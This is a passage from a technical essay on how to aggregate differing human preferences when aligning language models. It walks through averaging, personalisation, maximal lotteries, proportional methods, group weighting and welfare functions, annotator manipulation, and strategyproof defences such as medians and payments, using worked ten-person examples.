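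A quarter of the raters served as the test set, leaving about 80 comparisons per group, so each group's accuracy has a standard error of five or six points. The 6.3-point reduction in the gap could therefore be chance, but the overall gain of 21 points is too large for that. Separating the raters clearly helped, even though the clusters were weak. Their silhouette score was 0.199, and they matched the true groups only partly (0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). The test supports the narrow claim that a simple model fails when it pools incompatible tastes, but it doesn't show how much real annotators lose.

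### No record of disagreement

An average hides how much people's scores vary. The ten people's target gives two kinds of response the same score, 0.6. One is detailed and tactful, which A likes (2), B dislikes (−2) and C doesn't mind (0). The other is short and blunt, which A and B both like a little (1) and C hates (−3). Six people would welcome the first and nine the second, but a model trained on the target treats the two responses as equally good.

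Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, also criticizes pooled reward models because they can't distinguish evenly split annotators from indifferent ones. She adds that language models learn to exploit the resulting errors in the reward, but gives no experiment that isolates averaging as the cause.

Some developers discard the information even earlier. It is common to keep only the majority's choice when several annotators judge the same pair, so a 51–49 split and a unanimous verdict become identical training examples. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that this changes the voting rule behind the training from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

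In principle, the four-step procedure makes this loss easy to avoid. A developer who keeps the centroids can calculate the spread of the groups' scores for any response as Σ w_g(r_g(x) − r̄(x))². The spread is 3.24 for the detailed, tactful response and 1.44 for the short, blunt one. The developer could use it to decide when the model should ask what the user wants or offer two answers. Fine-tuning on the averaged score alone gives the shared model no information about the spread.

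### More uniform answers

Training can then make a response with a small lead almost the only one the model gives. In the ten-person example, the detailed, blunt response scores 1.2 on the target, 0.6 more than the next best. The starting model gives it 25% of the time. After training, that share rises to 42% with λ = 1, 59% with λ = 0.5 and over 99% with λ = 0.1. Researchers call this preference collapse. It results from the optimisation rather than the averaging itself, because a model trained for a single group would also converge on that group's favourite. But with separate models, A would get detailed answers and B short ones, so the population would still see different answers.

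A model that gives uniform answers also makes later disagreements harder to detect. If developers use its responses for the next round of comparisons, those responses may be too alike to reveal people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues found this problem even with ordinary sampling.

### The case for personal models

Gârbacea goes further and concludes from these losses that language models should learn each person's preferences instead of an aggregate. A single reward serves an "average user" who, like Daniels's average man, may not exist. People who differ from the majority in several ways are badly served on every one of those differences.

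She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and nobody loses, and cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation. But in Eldagla and colleagues' tests on chatbot preferences, personal vectors fitted to a few comparisons made predictions slightly worse, so a new user would have done better with the average. A personalised system also needs a shared starting point, and an average is an obvious candidate.

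Defenders of a shared target also reply that some rules need one answer for everyone. If a user asks for a stranger's home address, the stranger's safety can't depend on that user's preferences. Gârbacea agrees, and would keep the rules on factual accuracy, safety and harm to third parties the same for everyone. She would personalise tone, length and format freely, and allow personalisation on value-laden topics only with safeguards. These limits partly address her critics' worry about auditing billions of different models, although someone still has to decide where each limit lies. The problem of combining people's preferences also remains for the rules that apply to everyone.

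People may also want a compromise. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of five countries, people's choices formed a single peak around the balanced response. Someone who prefers a balanced answer loses little from a target in the middle. But this doesn't justify every average, because a weighted sum doesn't favour compromise for its own sake. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so a developer who wants the first response has to use a rule that penalises inequality.

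Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation has risks. A system that learns what persuades someone can manipulate them, and it can infer their politics or health from harmless-looking preferences. It may also show people only what they already agree with, or satisfy their current tastes so well that they never develop new ones. She replies that aggregated models influence people too, by making them more alike, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. That study looked at language models as people now use them, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from averaging preferences. Her case for personalisation is convincing for matters of style, where a wrong guess does little harm and users can correct it, but weaker for moral and political questions, where the risks she lists are greatest.

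### A few models for a few groups

A developer can preserve much of the information that a single average loses by training a few models, each on the centroid of one group's preferences. The remaining loss is the average squared distance between each person's preferences and the centroid used for their model. For the ten people, a second model removes about two thirds of the loss, and a third removes the rest.

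Each extra model needs its own training and safety tests, and the system has to send every user to the right one. Groups differ in how accurate this routing must be for them to benefit. Suppose A and B have separate models, and any mistake sends a person to the other group's model. With the scores from the earlier table, the shared model serves members of B so badly that they do better with separate models if the system places them correctly at least 25% of the time. Members of A already do fairly well under the shared model, so they need about 64%. A majority may therefore oppose a split that would help the minority.

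In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a small portfolio of models that covers a range of aggregation rules, from averaging to favouring whoever is worst off, rather than different groups of people. For any rule in the range, some model in the portfolio is close to the best. People can compare the results before they commit to a rule, but they still have to choose one.

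### Reward functions that reproduce the split

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward with a weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer the longer of two answers, functions with 60% of the weight should score it higher. The method needs no group labels and doesn't require anyone to keep the same preferences from one topic to the next.

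A small set of reward functions can roughly match how a population splits. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally. If a share p of the population prefers the first response to a question, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the typical error is therefore at most ten percentage points, regardless of the population's size. We can't observe real annotators' reward functions, so we have to learn the set from vote shares. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding an exactly calibrated set is NP-hard, meaning no known efficient method solves every case.

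They use a step-by-step approximation:

1. Train one reward model to match the observed vote shares.
2. Calculate the remaining error for each pair.
3. Train another reward model on those errors, add it to the set, and readjust all the weights.
4. Repeat until the error on new data stops falling.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B and four datasets in which several annotators, or several models acting as annotators, had judged each pair. Sets of two to four reward functions matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single function that always picks a side could, and the improvement tapered off at around six functions. This is a fairly low bar, because a function that always picks the majority's side counts as predicting 100–0, which is 40 points off on a question that splits people 60–40. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can avoid that error by predicting a 60% chance, although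 the policy trained on its scores may still strongly favour one side.

The resources needed grow in proportion to the number of reward functions, and each function also needs its own fine-tuned model. A system can then show the user several answers, select the model that suits the user, or pick a model at random with probability proportional to its weight. For sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these.

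Calibration also preserves different information than averaging does. In the earlier case, where 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 3, a set of functions calibrated to their settled preferences reproduces the 70–30 split but not the size of the loss. The average reflects the size of the loss, but the split can't be recovered from it. The functions in the set needn't correspond to real groups, because many different populations produce the same vote shares.

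### Lotteries over responses

A single shared model can also preserve disagreement by varying its answers. The maximal lottery, a rule from voting theory, assigns probabilities to the responses so that no other assignment would win more than half of head-to-head comparisons against it. Nash learning from human feedback targets this lottery when there is no drift penalty. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with five people's colour preferences. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so pooled reward training favours red. But three of the five people prefer blue to each of the other colours, so the maximal lottery always picks blue.

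Researchers trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from populations with differing preferences among red, blue and green. The model trained with ordinary RLHF answered red almost every time, while the one trained with a method that approximates the maximal lottery answered blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue, although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed. The lottery model still answered blue. The researchers then tried a population in which one majority preferred red to blue, another preferred blue to green, and a third preferred green to red. The lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, although the majority preferences gave no good reason to favour it.

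In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues aim to reach the same target with training spread across a population. Their method builds on EGGROLL, an evolution strategy that Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. An evolution strategy tries many slightly altered copies of a model and moves the parameters toward the alterations that did best. Each participant only has to send back one number per trial, so people could contribute their own preferences and computing power to one shared model. EGGROLL-IPO calculates that number with a loss that leads toward the maximal lottery. In three controlled experiments on cyclic preferences, the effect of irrelevant options and training on whole sequences, it outperformed a simpler version that scored each preference as plus or minus one.

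Maximal lotteries do little for an outvoted minority. They spread probability over several responses when majorities form a cycle, but a response that beats every other by 51 to 49 gets all the probability. In the colour example, two of the five people get their least favourite colour every time. Among the ten invented people, group A is a majority, so the lottery would always choose that group's favourite, the detailed, blunt response.

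Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. No rule can always choose a response that beats all others by majority and also guarantee every group's favourite some fixed fraction of the group's share. Their own method gives up the first property. For each response, it finds the lowest share of people who prefer it in any single comparison. The share of people who rank the response first can't be higher than this, so the method makes each response's probability proportional to that ceiling. For the five people, the ceilings are 60% for blue, 40% for red and 0% for green, which here match the first choices exactly:

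| Rule | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward training without a drift penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Proportional method | 40% | 0% | 60% |

With many responses the ceilings can be far too high, and the match is then only approximate.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method gave every film at least 49% of the probability that its share of first choices would justify. Pooled reward training and the maximal lottery gave some people's favourites no probability. But the proportional method's recommendations were less popular, beating a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, while those of the other two methods won 78% and 77%.

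The trade-off was milder when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B for two simulated groups who wanted different styles. The proportional method won 84.0% of comparisons with the original model, against 84.8% for DPO. It also raised the share of answers in the worst-served group's preferred style from 38% to 50% of that group's proportional share. Another language model sorted the answers by style, so these shares are rough. The method needs about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

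## How should groups be weighted, and can the average be manipulated?

Every averaged target needs group weights, and people's comparisons don't determine them. Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum but doesn't specify the weights either. A developer can weight groups equally, by how much data each supplied, or by each group's share of a population. The developer can also shift weight during training toward whichever group the model serves worst.

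### Four weightings of the same ten people

In the running example, groups A, B and C have six, three and one members, and their centroids for detail and bluntness are (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, −3). The table below adds two assumptions. In the first row, the member of C made 200 comparisons and everyone else made 20. In the third row, the annotators don't represent the model's users, 30% of whom belong to A, 50% to B and 20% to C.

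| Weighting | A | B | C | Target | Highest-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 | (0.32, −1.11) | Detailed, tactful |
| Share of annotators | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.6, 0.6) | Detailed, blunt |
| Share of users | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | (−0.4, 0.2) | Short, blunt |
| Equal by group | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0, −0.33) | Tactful, either length |

Developers seldom choose to weight people by how much data they provide, but pooling all the comparisons has this effect, and federated averaging does it by default. Annotators who label more comparisons have more accurate vectors, which would justify giving them extra weight if everyone's vector were an estimate of the same thing. When tastes differ, the extra weight favors the people who had more time to label.

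Weighting by population counts each person once, but the developer has to say which population. Current users are easy to count, though people who dislike the model may already have left.

Weighting groups equally protects small groups but gives each member of a large group less influence. Here the one member of C has as much influence as all six members of A combined. The target's cosine is 1 with C's centroid and −0.45 with those of A and B, so training moves the model away from what nine of the ten people want.

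Deciding whose labels to buy is also a weighting decision. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and fills in the rest with an AI model's guesses. The method gives each person a priority weight, and another parameter favours people whose labels are currently least accurate. The paper proves that maximising the unweighted average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget could meet every group's minimum requirement. With such a budget, suitable group weights always make it possible to meet all the requirements. In tests on simulated personas, the method gave priority to a chosen group and to the people whose preferences the labels represented worst. Buying correct labels for 20% of the comparisons then closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on AI labels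 and training only on correct ones.

### Drawing the groups also sets the weights

Suppose nobody's preferences change and the developer keeps equal group weights but splits A into two groups of three, perhaps by age. Both halves have the centroid (2, 1), so the target becomes (0.5, 0). Training now encourages detail and is neutral about bluntness. Splitting B instead gives (−0.5, 0), which encourages short answers.

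Anyone who draws the boundaries between groups can therefore steer the model while appearing to treat all groups alike. This is worrying because the boundaries are often arbitrary, for example when preferences vary along a continuum. Weighting groups by size avoids the problem. A developer who still wants equal weights needs a reason for the categories that doesn't depend on the result.

### From the mean to the minimum

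Instead of changing the weights, a developer can replace the average with a formula that gives more importance to low scores. An early example comes from Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that people with different political opinions could all accept. The study involved 3,211 people in Britain, who worked in small groups and wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A reward model then predicted how much each member would agree with a candidate statement. A welfare function, which turns individual utilities into one number for the group, combined the predictions u₁, …, uₙ:

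W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−a)]^(1/(1−a))

The number a controls how strongly the welfare formula penalizes inequality. The formula gives the mean when a = 0, approaches the geometric mean as a approaches 1, and approaches the minimum as a grows without limit. The system generated 16 candidates and kept the one with the highest welfare.

More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of models that had only been prompted. But the choice of welfare function did not reliably change their average agreement or the lowest agreement in a group. Perhaps the candidate statements were all conciliatory enough that the same ones did well under every welfare function. We can infer little from this result about choices where any answer must disappoint somebody.

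Bakker and colleagues assumed that utilities are comparable between people, and their formula also needs a meaningful zero. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Park and colleagues use a related family that accepts negative scores:

(1/α) log[(1/N) Σ e^(αrᵢ)]

Here α = 0 stands for the mean. The formula approaches the minimum as α falls toward −∞ and the maximum as α rises toward +∞. For the ten people, moderate changes in α change which response is best:

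| Response | α = 0 | α = −0.4 | α = −1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, blunt | 1.20 | 0.10 | −1.05 | −3 |
| Detailed, tactful | 0.60 | −0.09 | −0.87 | −2 |
| Short, blunt | 0.60 | 0.17 | −0.85 | −3 |
| Short, tactful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's preferred response wins under the mean. At α = −0.4, the short, blunt response wins because nine people like it a little. At α = −1, the short, tactful one wins because it leaves nobody with a negative score.

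Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms from social choice theory:

- **Monotonicity:** raising one person's score without lowering anyone else's is an improvement.
- **Symmetry:** it doesn't matter which person has which score.
- **Continuity:** small changes in scores never cause a sudden change in the collective decision.
- **Independence of unconcerned agents:** someone who scores two options equally has no effect on the choice between them.
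- **Translation independence:** adding constants to people's scores leaves the ranking of options unchanged.
- **The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle:** moving points from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement.

If the fifth axiom refers instead to multiplying everyone's scores by a constant, the result is the family that Bakker and colleagues used.

Two of the axioms hold for only part of Park and colleagues' family. At α = −1, scores of 2 and 0 for two people are worth 0.57, while scores of 1 and 1 are worth 1, as the transfer principle requires. At α = 0 the two pairs tie, and at α = 1 the unequal pair is worth more, 1.43. Translation independence holds if the same constant is added to everyone's scores, but the paper's definition allows a different constant for each person, and then only the mean satisfies it. For example, adding 3 to every score of the person in C changes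 none of that person's choices, but at α = −1 it makes the short, blunt response the best one. Shirali and colleagues raised this difficulty about targets based on the worst-off group, and it affects every rule between the mean and the minimum.

### Weights that adapt during training

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki compared several of these rules in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (December 2025). They trained Gemma-2-2B to answer questions from Pew's international surveys the way people in different countries do, treating each country as one group. Their PluralLLM predictor scored the model's output against each country's predicted answers, and a server combined the scores into one reward. All scores measured agreement on the same scale, which avoids the problem of comparing people's utilities.

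The server combined the groups' rewards using the average, the minimum, the maximum or an adaptive rule. The adaptive rule tracks how well the model has served each group g as a score h_g, and gives the group a weight α_g proportional to e^((1−h_g)/0.1). A group whose score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The combined reward is log[(1/N) Σ e^(α_g r_g)]. When there are many groups, this is close to a weighted average of their rewards, up to a constant factor.

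The fairness index is the average of 1/(1 + CV²) over all questions, where CV is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards on a question divided by their mean. The index measures only how equal the rewards are, so two groups with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.8, while two groups with 0.2 each score 1, the maximum. When the index reached 0.9, the adaptive rule switched to the plain average.

When the task was to predict the share of people choosing each answer, the rules gave similar results. They differed more when the model had to rank the answers by popularity. These are the results from training on a Borda-style reward, which gives more credit for placing the top answers correctly:

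| Rule | Fairness index | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Adaptive weighting gave the best average and the most equal scores, but the plain average served the worst-off country slightly better. (The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but its detailed results list that as the average.) The worst-off country scored lowest under training on the minimum, possibly because that method picks the worst-served country separately for each question and so never consistently prioritizes the country that is worst off overall.

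A larger study followed in April 2026. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, smoothed the record of past rewards, raised the threshold for plain averaging to 0.99, and tested three models. They also added OpinionQA, where the groups are American demographic categories. Each cell gives the average score over groups, then the worst group's score, on the ranking task:

| Model and survey | Average | Minimum | APPA |
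|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, countries | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, countries | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, countries | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Gemma-2-2B, US groups | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, US groups | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, US groups | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

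The paper's reported gain of up to 28% for the worst-served group comes from the first row, where the score is 0.461 instead of 0.359. The average gives every group equal weight, but that alone did not protect the worst-off country. Gemma's worst-country score was 0.434 before any fine-tuning, higher than after training on the average. APPA's advantage is much smaller for the American groups, and the minimum rule gave two of the three models a better worst-group score.

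When the models predicted the shares of answers in the country surveys, the fairness index was about 0.97 for the average and above 0.999 for both the minimum and APPA. The gap between the average and the minimum was 0.030 to 0.032 for all three models and all three measures of similarity, which is oddly constant for separately trained models. Both studies also score the models against PluralLLM's predictions, so errors in those predictions affect both training and evaluation.

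### Minimising the largest regret

The worst-off group may be one that no model could please, so Chidambaram and colleagues measure each group's regret, which is its average reward under a model trained for it alone minus its average reward under the shared model. They look for the shared model that makes the largest regret of any group as small as possible, subject to the usual drift penalty. Adding a constant to a group's rewards changes both averages equally and leaves its regret the same. Regret still depends on the scale of the rewards, so a group whose rewards are on a larger scale will tend to have larger regrets.

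Their algorithm builds on the separate models and group memberships from expectation–maximization (EM). It repeats three steps:

1. Run a few batches of DPO on everyone's comparisons, weighting each annotator by the current weights of the groups they probably belong to.
2. Estimate each group's regret from the probabilities that its own model and the shared model give to responses.
3. Raise the weights of the groups with the most regret.

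For the ten people, with a starting model that gives all four responses equally often and λ = 1, the regrets are:

| Shared model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| Trained on the average, weighted by size | 0.56 | 1.14 | 1.79 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

An exact solution guarantees that no other policy does better on the worst regret and the drift penalty combined, but not that most people gain from training. Here nine of the ten would have been better off with the starting model, because the rule doesn't use group size. The solution is equivalent to training on the target (0, −0.37), which is almost the target that equal group weights give. The guarantee also assumes that EM has found the true groups and the best policy for each. The three steps above are an approximation that takes less compute, and the version with a proof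 searches only among affine combinations of the groups' models.

### Guaranteeing a share of the answers

The proportional method of Kim and colleagues needs no group labels, because it defines a group as the people who share a favourite response. If a share w_k of people rank response k first, population-proportional alignment requires

π(k) ≥ α · w_k

for some α between 0 and 1, which may depend on the population. With α = 1, every response gets at least its share of first choices. Without a drift penalty, pooled reward training violates this for every positive α. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two responses, it always gives that response, and moving 0.2% of people to the other side reverses the outcome completely.

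The second condition limits manipulation. Even if everyone in a group changes their answers together, the probability of the group's favourite may not exceed γ₁w_k + γ₂, where w_k is the group's share of the population, γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. If γ₁ and γ₂ are both 0.5, a group with 20% of the population can raise its favourite's probability to at most 60%. Only a group that includes everybody can make its favourite certain. The condition doesn't remove an individual's incentive to lie.

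Picking one person at random and using their favourite would meet both conditions perfectly, but we can't tell from pairwise comparisons how many people have each favourite. Suppose half of one population ranks the options red, green, blue and the other half ranks them blue, green, red. In a second population, half rank them green, red, blue and half rank them blue, red, green. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, yet red is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore settle for weaker versions of both conditions. These concern only first choices, so they don't help a group whose second choice would have been a good compromise.

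### How one person can move the mean

With a plain mean, one person who knows everyone else's vectors can set the average to any value. If there are n people, the others' vectors add up to S, and the person wants the average to be t, they can report nt − S, which makes the total nt and the mean t.

The other nine people's vectors in the example add up to (6, 9). If the member of C wants the target to match their own vector, (0, −3), they report 10·(0, −3) − (6, 9) = (−6, −39). The mean then moves from (0.6, 0.6) to (0, −3). If two people with different aims try this, each has to keep offsetting the other's report, and the reports grow without limit.

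Equal group weights can make exaggeration even more effective. Suppose a member of A reports (20, 10) instead of (2, 1) and the developer runs k-means with three groups. The exaggerator gets their own group, the other five members of A form the second, and B and C share the third. With equal weights the target is (6.83, 3.67), whereas it would have been (0, −0.33) if everyone had been honest.

Extreme exaggeration is much harder when annotators choose between responses, as they usually do, than when they report vectors. They can lie only by choosing as someone with different preferences would. A person who picks the tactful response 20 times out of 20 gets an estimated weight of about −3.7 on bluntness, using the correction that adds half a choice to each side. Its magnitude grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so reaching −39 would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.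 Manipulation is a greater danger if people set their own weights directly, or if one person can open many accounts.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse annotators who choose according to a vector that misstates their preferences. They prove that a single strategic annotator can make an existing method based on average welfare almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the annotator overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, so the other annotators' reports don't counteract it.

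### Limiting the length of vectors

A simple defence is to shorten every vector that exceeds a maximum length L. If the honest vector is also within the limit, lying can then move the mean by at most 2L/n. For L = 3 this is 0.6 with ten people and 0.006 with a thousand. These are the best reports for the member of C, who cares only about bluntness:

| Longest vector allowed | Report | Average |
|---|---|---|
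| No limit | (−6, −39) | (0, −3) |
| 10 | (0, −10) | (0.6, −0.1) |
| 3 | (0, −3), the truth | (0.6, 0.6) |

With a limit of 10, one person can still turn the model slightly against bluntness. A limit of 3 removes that person's incentive to exaggerate, but people with shorter vectors still have an incentive to do so.

However, a limit reduces sincere strong preferences as well as exaggerated ones. In the earlier case where 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 3, the true average is −0.2. A limit of 1 reduces the losses to 1 and raises the average to +0.4, so training would favour the harmful option. A limit also doesn't stop a coordinated campaign, because m people acting together can move the mean by up to 2Lm/n.

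### Using a median instead

Exaggeration has much less effect on a median than on a mean. Suppose the median weight on bluntness is higher than yours. Reporting an even lower weight leaves the median where it is, and reporting a weight above the median can only move it further from yours. For a single feature, then, people who want the result as close as possible to their own value can never do better than reporting that value honestly.

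With several features, the coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. For the ten people, this gives (2, 1), which is A's own vector. The member of C cannot change this result, whatever they report, but the honest preferences of B and C have no effect on it either. The median of the three group centroids is (0, 1), so the choice of groups matters here too.

People can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences when features come bundled together. Suppose every detailed answer also has a list, and three people's preference vectors for detail and lists are (−2, 1), (1, −2) and (1, 2). The coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), so the model gives the detailed answer with its list. The first person scores that answer −2 + 1 = −1 and would prefer a short, plain one. If they claim to dislike lists by reporting (−2, −3), the median becomes (1, −2) and the model gives the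 short answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each median weight, and nobody gains by misstating one preference to influence another. In real responses, features can rarely be set this independently. They prove that without some such assumption, any method that always rewards honesty achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of annotators. The proof adapts a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed responses.

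Because fitted vectors contain errors, their algorithm computes a range of plausible vectors for each annotator and all the medians those ranges allow. It then picks the policy whose worst result over these medians is best. An annotator can still gain from lying, but by an amount that shrinks roughly with √(d/n), for d features and n comparisons per annotator. If the comparisons cover the relevant responses well, the loss in average welfare is at most on the order of

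√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

With 1,000 annotators and ten features, the first term is 0.1. Ignoring constants, reducing the second term to 0.1 would take a billion comparisons from each annotator. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but it guarantees little for datasets of realistic size. In some populations, the median also never approaches the mean. With a thousand copies of each of the ten people, the median would still be (2, 1) and the mean (0.6, 0.6).

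The coordinate-wise median also depends on the axes, which are often arbitrary in a learned feature map. The geometric median doesn't change when the axes rotate, and it also resists exaggeration because each person's pull on it is equally strong, however far away their vector is. But people can still gain by changing the direction of their pull. If three people have the vectors (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 2), the geometric median is about (0.96, 0.06). If the third person reports (1.42, 2.40) instead, the median moves to (0.71, 0.33), and its distance from their true vector falls from 2.20 to 2.11. Like the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median ignores B and C among the ten people.

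### Charging people for their influence

Park and colleagues keep the developer's chosen average and use payments to make lying unprofitable. In their version, annotators state a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. The researchers first show that people can also manipulate a rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to total 100%. For example, if one person thinks the first of two answers deserves 60% and everyone else thinks it deserves 20%, honest reports give it one third. If that person instead claims to favour it by 13 to 2, it gets exactly the 60% they wanted.

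Their remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The system chooses the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Each person then pays for the harm they caused the others, which is the others' total distance from the result minus what it would have been without that person's report. A person's own distance plus their payment therefore equals everyone's total distance, less an amount they can't influence. The system already minimises that total distance if the person tells the truth, so they can't gain by lying.

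The same logic works with squared distance, which the mean minimizes. On bluntness alone, nine people want a weight of 1 and the member of C wants −3. If everyone is honest, the mean is 0.6, and the member of C has a loss of 3.6² = 12.96 and pays 9 × 0.4² = 1.44. If that person reports −39, the mean becomes −3 and their loss disappears, but the payment rises to 9 × 4² = 144.

The charges fall mainly on people with unusual preferences. Each of the other nine people pays only about 0.02, so an honest dissenter pays about eighty times as much for little influence on the result. The mechanism also assumes that money and dissatisfaction can be measured in the same unit, but the same charge deters a rich person less than a poor one. People who exaggerate together can lower one another's payments, since each makes the other's report look less unusual. Park and colleagues suggest that governments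 could impose the charges as taxes, or that companies could adjust what they pay annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications, so they turned to medians.
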